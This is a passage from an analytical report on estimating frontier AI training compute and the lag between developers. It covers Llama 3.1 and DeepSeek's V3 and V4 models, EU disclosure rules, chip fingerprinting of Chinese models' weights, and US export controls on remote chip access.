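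Such large disagreements appear uncommon. Erben and colleagues find that the two methods give similar results when developers disclose all the inputs. They cite earlier work in which the results differed by at most a factor of two, equivalent to about five months of lag, even when some inputs were guessed.

### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta released enough about Llama 3.1 405B for outsiders to estimate its compute both ways. The model is dense, which means that every token passes through all its parameters. It has 405 billion of them and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the count is

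6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP

which matches Meta's published figure. For the hardware method, the 30.84 million GPU-hours come to 1.11e11 seconds of work by a single H100. Meta reports that each chip achieved about 4.0e14 FLOP/s in the main configuration with 16,384 chips, or 41 per cent of its peak speed. The product is

1.11e11 × 4.0e14 ≈ 4.4e25 FLOP (own arithmetic)

The hardware figure is 17 per cent higher than the simple count and 9 per cent higher than the detailed count of 4.06e25. If training compute grows 5x a year, the 17 per cent difference equals little more than a month of growth (own arithmetic). Some of the difference may come from time lost to interruptions. Meta lists more than 400 during training, 148 of them from faulty GPUs. The GPU-hours may also include some post-training, which the published total excludes.

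This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent measurements would be. Engineers calculate this type of utilization from the tokens processed per second and the operations each token requires, so the hardware figure already depends on a similar count of operations. The comparison mainly confirms that Meta's token count, training speed and GPU-hours are consistent with one another.

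A fairer test of the hardware method is to ignore Meta's utilization figure and use the typical range of 30 to 50 per cent. An outsider who knew the chips and hours would then have estimated between 3.3e25 and 5.5e25 FLOP (own arithmetic). Both counts fall toward the lower end of that range. Not knowing the utilization would have changed the estimated lag by at most a few months.

### Reading compute back from test scores

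When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores. The researchers use models whose compute they know to fit an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, relating score to compute. From these curves, they estimate how much compute a typical model would need to match the scores of the model in question. They check the method by holding out some benchmark results and seeing whether the estimates remain reasonable. They also consider what they know about the developer's chips.

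The method works best among similar models. Meta fitted curves to training runs of up to 1e22 FLOP and used them to predict how its largest model, trained with almost 4,000 times as much compute, would score on a set of science questions. The prediction was only slightly too low. Models from different companies vary more in how efficiently they use compute, so for the leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI limited the comparison to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

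Scores also become less informative near the top of a benchmark. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the Llama 3 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters scored 69.4, 83.6 and 87.3. All three trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so their pretraining compute was roughly proportional to their size. One extra point corresponded to about 17 per cent more compute between the two smaller models and about 60 per cent more between the two larger ones. At 5x growth a year, 60 per cent more compute is a lag of three and a half months (own arithmetic). Small changes in how the questions are asked can also move a score by a point.

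The more serious problem is circularity. Suppose Birch trained its model with 1e26 FLOP, but used such good data that the model scores as well as a typical one trained with 3e26. An analyst who infers compute from the curve will record 3e26. On a chart of scores against compute, Birch's model will then lie exactly on the curve, because the analyst used the curve to place it. A dataset with many such entries would seem to show that compute predicts capability almost perfectly, although those entries contain no independent information about compute. It would also hide Birch's more efficient training, which is one of the main things a comparison of compute with capability can reveal.

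Epoch AI therefore advises researchers to exclude these estimates from studies of how benchmark scores depend on compute, and labels them in its database so that users can filter them out. The same advice applies to comparisons of compute lags with capability lags, because a compute lag calculated from test scores is a capability lag in different units. Its agreement with the lag on capability tests would not be independent evidence for either.

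### From a data center to a training run

Satellite images show when a data center goes up and roughly how large it is, and permits may state how much power the site can use. Epoch AI converts between power and the number of chips with the formula

power = chips × power per chip × 1.82 × PUE

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Multiplying that by 1.82 adds the rest of the computing equipment, such as ordinary processors, network switches and storage. Multiplying again by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the site's total power to the power of its computing equipment, adds cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI cites a US government report that puts PUE at 1.14 for specialized AI data centers in 2023. With these figures, 100,000 H100s need about 145 megawatts (own arithmetic). Conversely, an analyst who finds a 145-megawatt site and believes it houses H100s can infer that it has about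 100,000 of them.

The type of chip is often the weakest part of the estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) finds that the number of operations leading systems perform per unit of energy has grown by a factor of about 1.34 each year. If an analyst estimates a site's speed from its power use and assumes chips two years older than the real ones, the estimate will be too low by a factor of about 1.8 (own arithmetic).

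Analysts can estimate compute from the spending reported in company filings. Epoch AI estimates a system's hardware cost by multiplying the list price of its chips by about 1.7 (own arithmetic), which covers servers and networking and allows for a bulk discount. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, a $1 billion system would contain about 19,000 chips. Pilz and colleagues consider their cost estimates accurate within a factor of three in 90 per cent of cases. Filings add uncertainty because capital spending also pays for buildings and ordinary servers. Chip makers' sales figures help establish how many chips exist, but they do not show what each customer trained.

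Once an analyst has a number of chips, the hardware formula gives the largest run that they could complete in a given time. For 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilization, the result is

100,000 × 7.78e6 s × 9.89e14 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 3.1e26 FLOP (own arithmetic)

This figure is a ceiling because it assumes the company used every chip for one run throughout the 90 days. Companies also need chips for experiments and for serving users, and chips fail. With 100,000 GPUs, a hardware failure occurs about every 30 minutes, according to Erben and colleagues.

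A real run can fall far below the ceiling, as Llama 3.1's did. Meta's cluster had about 24,000 H100s, but the company used at most about 16,000 for this model. Someone who knew only the cluster's size and made the same assumptions about time and utilization would have calculated a ceiling of 7.4e25 FLOP, nearly twice the published total. Treating that ceiling as an estimate of the compute used would have put Meta about five months further ahead than it was (own arithmetic).

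The limit also depends on its assumptions. Erben and colleagues say that recent frontier runs usually last two to four months, which would put the limit for 100,000 H100s between about 2e26 and 4e26 FLOP. Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout could double it (own calculation). A company that spreads one run over several sites can exceed the limit for any one of them.

### How much of the hardware outsiders can see

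Pilz and colleagues assembled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They counted a system if it stood on a single campus, contained chips suitable for AI training and was at least 1 per cent as fast as the fastest such system at the time. They found the systems through automated web searches, existing lists and manual research. Most of the information came from company announcements, the Top500 public ranking of supercomputers and Epoch AI's database of models. To measure trends, they kept the 389 systems whose operation they could confirm with high certainty and fitted lines to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when those systems began operating.

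The researchers estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They compared the combined speed of the systems with public estimates of chip production and sales. Coverage is better at the frontier, where the dataset includes about half the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. It also differs greatly between companies, with about half of Meta's capacity included and none of Apple's. Government systems are probably overrepresented because governments disclose more than companies do.

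These gaps make the dataset a poor basis for ranking companies, and Pilz and colleagues avoid ranking them. Adding one large system could noticeably change even each country's share of the recorded capacity. China's share rose to about 40 per cent in early 2022 and fell to about 15 per cent by March 2025, but the researchers are unsure whether the rise was real.

The most compute a cluster could supply can be a loose upper bound on what a real training run used. Pilz and colleagues estimated the computing speed that the largest training runs required by dividing each run's compute by its length and assuming 40 per cent utilization. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned systems were consistently about ten times as fast as those runs required. An analyst who assumed that a run used all the compute such a system could supply would overestimate the run's compute tenfold and the developer's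 position by 17 months.

Dividing every ceiling by ten would not solve the problem, because the ratio between capacity and final run clearly varies between companies, and for most of them outsiders don't know it. xAI's Colossus, the fastest system in the dataset, had a peak speed of 2.0e20 FLOP/s in March 2025, enough for about 6e26 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilization (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released that July, is close to that amount, at 5e26 FLOP.

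### Confidence grades as years of error

Epoch AI grades its compute estimates "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative". An estimate is "Confident" if the total is published, if an analyst can calculate it without guesswork, or if it is based on hardware and only the utilization is missing. Estimates with more serious ambiguities, such as an unknown number format, may be graded "Likely". If the analyst has to infer basic facts such as the hardware and the length of the run, the estimate is usually "Speculative". Each grade corresponds to a 90 per cent interval, which the lag formula converts into time.

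| Grade | Interval for training compute | Error in the lag at 5x growth |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3x either way | 0.7 years |
| Likely | within 10x either way | 1.4 years |
| Speculative | within 31x either way | 2.1 years |

(The errors in years are own arithmetic.)

These errors apply when the analyst knows the other model's compute exactly, but normally both figures are uncertain. If their errors are independent and roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the error in the lag is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors.

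| Grades of the two models | Interval for their compute ratio | Error in the lag at 5x growth |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and Confident | within 5x | 1.0 years |
| Confident and Speculative | within 37x | 2.2 years |
| Likely and Likely | within 26x | 2.0 years |
| Speculative and Speculative | within about 130x | 3.0 years |

(All own arithmetic.)

If both estimates are rated "Likely", the leader's estimated compute would have to be 26 times the follower's before the interval ruled out the follower being ahead. A tenfold gap between two "Speculative" estimates gives a lag of 1.4 years, with an interval from the apparent follower being 1.6 years ahead to 4.5 years behind (own arithmetic).

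Intervals this wide probably overstate the uncertainty for many models. The grade reflects the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a poorly known dataset can lower the grade of a model with well-known compute. The grades are also coarse, as GPT-4's "Speculative" rating shows. Erben and colleagues repeat a second-hand report that its training used about 25,000 Nvidia A100s. If that is right, a run of two to four months at 20 to 60 per cent utilization would have taken between 8e24 and 4.7e25 FLOP, using the Commission's peak speed of 3e14 FLOP/s for the chip (own arithmetic). This range is within about 2.5x of Epoch's figure of 2e25 in either direction, far less than 31x. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the report is true.

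Errors can also cancel when an analyst compares two developers. If both use the same chips and the analyst assumes 40 per cent utilization when both achieved 30 per cent, each total is a third too high but their ratio is correct. Comparisons between companies with similar hardware are therefore somewhat more reliable than the table suggests. The errors do not cancel in this way when an analyst compares a published total for one company with a cluster ceiling for another, because only the ceiling is biased upward.

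### What developers disclose, and to whom

Closed developers now release mostly partial details, such as the minimum number of chips used to train GPT-6 Astra. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods and how it divided its compute.

European regulators can obtain much more. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, within two weeks of meeting the threshold of 1e25 FLOP, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They must also keep records of how they estimated the compute. The Commission lets them count operations or track their hardware, as long as they believe the result is accurate within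 30 per cent. For a single model, an error of that size equals two to three months of progress at 5x annual growth (own arithmetic), compared with more than two years for a "Speculative" estimate.

The legal total differs from the totals in public databases. The Commission wants developers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, even the samples they discard. They may leave out tests of the finished model, exploratory research, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models that only grade answers. When a model is distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a stronger model, the compute used to train the stronger model does not count.

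Erben and colleagues would have preferred to exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data. They argue that generating the data does not directly change the model's parameters, that developers can reuse it for other models, and that an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote a given text. But they acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the things to count. A developer that trains heavily on its own models' outputs could therefore report a much larger total to the Commission than outsiders would calculate from the trained model's parameter and token counts.

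The public has no general right to see these figures. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* explains that developers prepare one set of documentation for the AI Office and national authorities and another for companies that build on their models. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits developers that sign the EU's voluntary code to giving the AI Office their model documentation on request. An earlier version, the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), encouraged them to consider publishing the documentation but did not require it. The public summary that the Act requires covers the content used for training, not compute.

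The Commission has committed to protecting trade secrets in the information it collects. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As disclosures accumulate, the AI Office may be able to compare many developers' compute precisely enough to estimate the lag between them to within a few months, while outside analysts continue to work from chip counts and second-hand reports.

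## Why estimates for DeepSeek and other Chinese developers are uncertain

DeepSeek has described some of its training runs more fully than almost any other leading developer. For V3, the language model it released in December 2024, it published the size of the model, the amount of training data, the type and number of chips, and the hours they ran. An analyst can use these figures to estimate V3's training compute quite closely. But DeepSeek's compute stock, meaning all the chips it owns or can rent, is in dispute, so an analyst can only guess what else it could have trained. For most other Chinese developers, both training compute and compute stock are poorly known.

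### DeepSeek-V3 counted twice

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data. The usual six operations per active parameter and token give

6 × 3.7e10 × 1.48e13 ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP (own arithmetic)

The same report puts the whole training at 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 made to comply with earlier American export rules. It computes as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The hours come to 1.0e10 seconds of work by one chip, and at a third of the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic the hardware method gives

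1.0e10 × 9.89e14 × 0.33 ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP (own arithmetic)

A utilization of one third is the value that makes the two results agree, so this comparison only checks whether DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other. They are, because one third is within the typical range for large training runs.

Some commentators doubted DeepSeek's reported total for V3 because the model outperformed Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained with about twice the compute. Epoch AI attributes the difference mainly to better algorithms and finds no evidence that DeepSeek under-reported its costs. If anything, it considers the reported chip-hours high for a model of this design.

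Outsiders can verify only one of the two numbers in the count, the model's size. DeepSeek released V3's weights (the trained values of its parameters), so anyone can work out the size, as Epoch AI did from the configuration file. The other number, the training tokens, comes from DeepSeek, and outsiders can't check it. If the company had used twice as many tokens as it reported, V3's compute would be twice as high and its compute lag five months shorter at 5x annual growth. The reported chip-hours would then imply that the chips ran at almost 70 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, far above the typical range, although faster 8-bit arithmetic could explain part of that (own arithmetic).

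*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 11 times as many chip-hours to train and performed about as well or worse. Llama also used 11.6 times as many FLOP. By this report's calculation from these figures, V3 was a year and a half behind Llama in training compute. Both developers published the figures needed for this comparison, so the estimate is probably off by a few months at most.

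### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek estimated V3's training cost at $5.576 million by multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining accounts for $5.328 million of this, training the model to handle longer texts for $238,000, and post-training for $10,000. According to the technical report, the total excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips.

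This figure is what it would cost to rent chips for one training run. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, objects to using it as the cost of the model. The analysis estimates DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly 290 times as much (own arithmetic). That sum would pay for years of experiments, serving users, and the financial trading of High-Flyer, the hedge fund that spun off DeepSeek in 2023.

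Cost estimates are not a good basis for measuring a compute gap, because they depend on the price assumed for GPU time. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. At $4, the estimated cost would double, but the number of operations used in training would be the same.

### R1 and V4

DeepSeek made R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, by applying reinforcement learning to V3. The original R1 paper gives no compute total, so Epoch AI estimated it from the training procedure. The first and main phase ran for about 8,000 training steps. Based on DeepSeek's earlier work, Epoch assumed that each step used 1,024 questions, with 64 attempted answers to each. The answers averaged about 4,000 tokens, for a total of about two trillion tokens.

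Epoch AI counted eight operations per active parameter and token instead of the usual six, because V3's attention mechanism needs a lot of compute to generate long answers. This gives 6.1e23 FLOP for the first phase of reinforcement learning, about 18 per cent of V3's pretraining compute (own arithmetic). The least certain input is the number of questions per step, which could well have been 512. That would halve the estimate. DeepSeek then ran a second phase of reinforcement learning, for which less detail is public and which may have used as much compute as the first.

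R1's total training compute, including V3's, is between about 3.6e24 and 4.5e24 FLOP, depending on these two assumptions. The difference between the low and high estimates corresponds to less than two months of lag (own arithmetic).

Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek left R1's compute out of the paper because the figure would have revealed how many chips it has. Epoch AI's calculation makes a very large hidden total unlikely. The chips would have had to run at about 5 per cent of their peak speed for the reinforcement learning to take as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining. Epoch also valued the generated tokens at DeepSeek's customer prices and got at most $2.2 million. It did not try to estimate the cost of discarded experiments or of writing other training data.

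DeepSeek released V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash in April 2026. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the number of active parameters and training tokens for each model, so their training compute is as simple to estimate as V3's.

| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining compute, own arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3e24 FLOP |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5e24 FLOP |
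| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7e24 FLOP |

The report also describes the data as "more than 32T tokens", and exactly 32 trillion would give 9.4e24 FLOP for V4-Pro. On either figure, V4-Pro came sixteen months after V3 and took about three times as much compute. That is growth of roughly 2.2x a year (own arithmetic), well below the rate at the frontier.

Grok 4 used an estimated 52 times as much training compute as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which puts V4-Pro about two and a half years behind if training compute grows 5x a year (own calculation). Most of the uncertainty in that lag comes from the estimate for Grok 4, the American model, which Epoch AI labels "Speculative". DeepSeek has published both inputs to the compute estimate for V4-Pro.

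The V4 report's sections on infrastructure and pretraining don't specify the training chip, cluster size or number of chip-hours. They mention Huawei's Ascend chips only because DeepSeek tested one piece of software on them as well as on Nvidia's. The hardware method, which helped confirm V3's total, therefore can't be used for V4.

### DeepSeek's disputed chip stock

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Patel and colleagues believe that it has access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, a later model for the Chinese market. Both numbers could be right, although people often quote them against each other. The first is the size of a single cluster, and the second is an estimate of all the Hopper chips DeepSeek can use.

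DeepSeek itself reported the smaller number, which is consistent with the other figures in the V3 report. Its cluster took 3.7 days to train on each trillion tokens. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.69 million chip-hours, within 1 per cent of the 2.664 million reported for pretraining (own arithmetic).

SemiAnalysis presents the larger number, 50,000 chips, as a belief based on its own model of the chip market. It attributes about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s to DeepSeek. Most of the other 30,000 would presumably be H20s, but the analysis mentions only orders for these. The chips are in several places, and DeepSeek shares them with High-Flyer, which uses some for trading. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the export controls, which makes a large stock plausible, but the 50,000 does not include these older chips. The estimate is almost two years old, and outsiders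 have no inventory to check it against.

Estimating V3's training compute from DeepSeek's chip stock would give a figure that is far too high. The 20,000 H800s and H100s alone could complete a run of about 6e25 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilization. That is 19 times the compute V3 actually used, a difference equivalent to 22 months of lag (own arithmetic).

DeepSeek's chip stock may leave it with a lot of computing capacity for other work. If SemiAnalysis is right about those 20,000 chips, training V3 took only 1.6 per cent of the chip-hours available in a year (own arithmetic). Serving users and trading would have used some of the rest, and research could have used a great deal.

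### Export rules and the reasons for silence

American rules give Chinese developers a reason to say little about their hardware. Nvidia may sell its H200 and H20 chips to China, but not its newer Blackwell chips, and the US government takes 25 per cent of the revenue from the permitted sales, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January also caps a permitted product's total shipments to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers.

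In guidance issued in May, BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, confirmed that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) that this applies to subsidiaries in any country. A Chinese developer that reported training on its own Blackwell cluster could be giving regulators evidence against itself.

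DeepSeek disclosed that it used H800 chips for V3 but does not name the chips it used for V4. The timing fits the explanation that export controls discourage disclosure, but commercial secrecy could also explain the change, and American developers publish even less. DeepSeek has been open about its shortage of chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes its chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money.

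### Traces of restricted chips

In November 2026, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue published evidence about the missing hardware details. His Unemployment Labs report, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, examines the published weights of Chinese models for traces of the chips used to create them.

Before training starts, a program fills the model's parameters with random-looking numbers calculated from a starting value called a seed. The layout of these numbers depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes most of the parameters, but a few stay almost exactly at their initial values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduce those values.

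Six models from four companies matched Blackwell chips, including V4-Flash, V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. V3 matched Hopper chips, which DeepSeek had disclosed using. With so many combinations, the strongest match expected by chance should be about 8 standard deviations, but the strongest evidence for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

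The Vietnamese news site Soha reports in *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* that, in the test on real hardware, a Blackwell B300 reproduced 461 of the 469 rows DePue had selected from V4-Flash's weights. An H100 could not reproduce them. The article also notes that the public code covers only five sets of weights, not including V4-Pro's, and that no outside team has fully repeated the tests on physical chips. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he does not name them.

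The traces identify the chip that created the first values, but a developer could have started a model on one type of chip and trained it on another. The weights also don't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law.

DePue estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with a possible range of 750 to 6,000. He started from the same parameter and token counts and divided by an assumed chip speed, so his estimate does not independently confirm V4-Pro's compute. For V3, his method gives about the same number of Hopper chips, and the 2,048 that DeepSeek actually used falls within that estimate.

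The generation of chip matters a great deal to a compute estimate when an analyst has only a number of chips, but makes no difference when the model's parameters and training tokens are published. DePue's figures imply that a Blackwell chip does roughly three times the work of a Hopper chip, because V4-Pro took three times V3's compute on a similar estimated number of chips. Assuming the wrong generation would shift the estimated lag by about eight months (own arithmetic).

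### Smuggled chips

Smuggling makes China's total stock of chips uncertain, and estimates of how much occurs vary widely. As explained earlier, trade records for 2024–25 are consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips passing through Malaysia. UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models* reports a much larger estimate, attributed to Epoch AI via TechCrunch, that around 2 million advanced chips reached China in those two years through schemes that hid the final recipient. At an illustrative $30,000 each, those chips would have cost $60 billion, 20 times the Malaysian figure (own arithmetic).

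The larger figure could include other routes, but it comes through two news outlets, which may have altered it. It deserves little weight without Epoch's own account. Even a reliable national total would not show which company has the chips, so it would help to estimate what Chinese developers could do together but would be little use for estimating how far behind any one of them is.

### Clusters rented abroad

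Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power in other countries. Until November 2026, American controls covered chip shipments but largely did not restrict this remote use.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites the estimate from a Nikkei Asia report. If it is right, a count of only the chips inside China would need multiplying by 1.33 for 2026 and by 1.5 for 2027. Applying these corrections to a training run would shorten the lag by two months and three months, respectively (own arithmetic).

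The error for a single company can be much larger. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips, worth more than $2.5 billion, were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. An analyst who looked only at data centers in China would miss these chips. If each does three times the work of an H100, the cluster could complete a run of about 3e26 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilization, about 30 times V4-Pro's pretraining compute (own arithmetic). It is unknown whether ByteDance will use the chips for one large run, many small ones or serving users.

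Outsiders have difficulty telling which developer is using a rented cluster, even when they can see the building and identify its operator. They learn who the tenants are only if someone reveals it, and tenants can change without any visible construction.

### Huawei's chips

Chinese developers also have domestic chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend series, but it is hard to estimate how many exist. Factories make many chips on each silicon wafer, and the yield is the share that work. If an analyst knows the number of wafers but not whether the yield is 30 or 60 per cent (illustrative figures), the estimate of working chips could be off by a factor of two. Not knowing the number of wafers adds to the error, and so does uncertainty about how much of their peak speed the chips reach in training.

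This probably matters little for DeepSeek's training runs so far. Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had announced partnerships with Huawei but had done very little with Huawei's chips. DePue's traces suggest that V4 was trained on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's tests on Huawei's Ascend chips suggest that it wants to run its models on them, which would free an unknown number of Nvidia chips for training.

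Other developers may depend much more on domestic chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, reports that it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialized AI chips. Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the model's published weights.

### Number formats and slower connections

V3 also shows how far off the hardware method can be when the number format is unclear. DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H800's peak speed. An analyst who knew only the chip-hours and assumed the usual utilization of 30 to 50 per cent would get 3.0e24 to 5.0e24 FLOP using the 16-bit peak, a range that includes the count. Using the 8-bit peak, the analyst would get 6.0e24 to 9.9e24 FLOP, or 1.8 to 3 times the count, and the estimated lag would be off by four to eight months (own arithmetic).

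The estimates depend even on the exact version of the chip. Epoch AI assumed a version of the H800 with an 8-bit peak of 1.5e15 FLOP/s, which is somewhat less than twice the 16-bit figure used above. It calculated that V3's pretraining achieved 23 per cent of that peak.

Epoch AI attributes the low utilization to traffic between chips. V3 sends each token to eight of 256 experts, most of them on other chips. If DeepSeek had not organized this traffic carefully, just one of the transfers each token requires would have added up to 11 days of a 55-day run, and all of them together might have taken longer than the run. The H800's slow connections made the problem worse. An assumed utilization of 40 per cent is therefore more likely to be too high for Chinese developers who train such models on export-compliant chips, which would make their compute lag look too short.

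### Experiments, reinforcement learning and teacher models

A model's training compute does not include experiments, but they matter when comparing research compute, and little is known about DeepSeek's experiments. According to Patel and colleagues, the company spent months developing the attention mechanism in V3. The V3 report does not quantify the company's experiments, and SemiAnalysis's spending figures do not separate them from other uses.

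Total training compute includes reinforcement learning, which is the largest known omission from the V4 estimate of 9.7e24 FLOP, calculated from parameters and tokens. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming and other fields, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them. The estimate excludes the compute used for all of these steps.

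If the later stages of V4-Pro's training took a tenth as much compute as pretraining, the total would rise to 1.07e25 FLOP and the lag would barely change. If they took as much as pretraining, V4-Pro's compute would double and its lag would be five months shorter (own arithmetic). The legal effect could be greater, because V4-Pro's pretraining is 3 per cent below the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP. A reinforcement learning run half the size of Epoch's estimate for R1's first phase would take the total over that threshold (own arithmetic).

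It is harder to decide how to count the compute used to train teacher models. DeepSeek used distillation to teach V3 to reason, with a model from its R1 series as the teacher. V3's post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours, which cannot include training the teacher. If the teacher's reinforcement learning used as much compute as the first phase of R1's, adding it would raise V3's total by 18 per cent, equivalent to a little over a month of lag (own arithmetic). Patel and colleagues also believe that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models. If so, part of V3's ability may come from computation counted only in OpenAI's total. Assigning all of an OpenAI model's training compute to DeepSeek would not be sensible, however, since OpenAI trained the model for other purposes.

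### ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu

The evidence about the other large Chinese developers is thinner, and it differs in kind from one company to the next.

Moonshot AI is the developer most similar to DeepSeek, since it publishes its models' weights and named the H800 as the chip behind Kimi K2 and K2.5. Kimi K3, from July 2026, matches Blackwell hardware in DePue's analysis. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, had already cited American intelligence that Moonshot used banned chips, according to UA.News. DePue estimates that K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. He used the same method for V4-Pro, and the two estimates together imply that K3 took roughly 1e25 FLOP (own arithmetic). His wider range for K3 runs from 1,000 to 8,000 chips. Much of this eightfold spread must reflect uncertainty about chip speed and the length of the run, because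 the range for V4-Pro is just as wide even though its parameter and token counts are public. If the spread were all uncertainty about compute, it would equal 15 months of lag.

A single model can be trained on more than one generation of hardware. Most of the weights in Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code date from the company's Hopper period, but a small part matches Blackwell, so a hardware estimate that assigned the whole model to either generation would be wrong.

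Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was trained with 1.5e25 FLOP, which is more than the count for V4-Pro, but it labels the estimate "Speculative", so it is uncertain which model used more compute. The newest Qwen and Zhipu GLM models that DePue could read match Hopper chips. This match does not show whether the hardware was legal or restricted, because the H800, the H100 and the H200 leave the same trace. Zhipu's stock-market filings give some information about its total compute, but not about individual models.

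ByteDance has the largest reported cluster of the four developers, but the least is publicly known about what it trains. Its main Doubao models are closed, so outsiders can't count their parameters or examine their weights. The Malaysian cluster could support large training runs in the future, but it doesn't show how much compute ByteDance has used in past ones. DeepSeek and Moonshot may therefore appear further behind or further ahead of ByteDance than they really are, because analysts rely on published details for those two companies and on chip reports for ByteDance.

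### The rules of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department extended its AI chip controls to remote use. Suppliers now need a license for any data center in the world that serves companies headquartered in China above a set amount of computing power (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Exporters also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the export requirement if they file monthly reports. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

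The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. Under American export rules, a chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, or little more than a third of the cluster that trained V3. A cluster at the threshold would need about five months to repeat V3's pretraining at the same utilization (own arithmetic). Training near the frontier requires far more chips, so a Chinese developer could hardly do it in one overseas data center without a licence.

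Companies reacted before the rule appeared. On 12 November, Reuters' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cited three unnamed people who said Chinese firms were trying to reserve computing power abroad. The firms feared tighter controls after a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspect of helping Chinese customers obtain restricted chips. Megaspeed denies diverting chips illegally. Nvidia told data center operators that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*.

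Overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). This rule may eventually help the American government learn which developer uses which cluster, which satellite images cannot show. Public estimates would improve only if officials released the information, and could get worse if developers moved to operators who conceal their customers.

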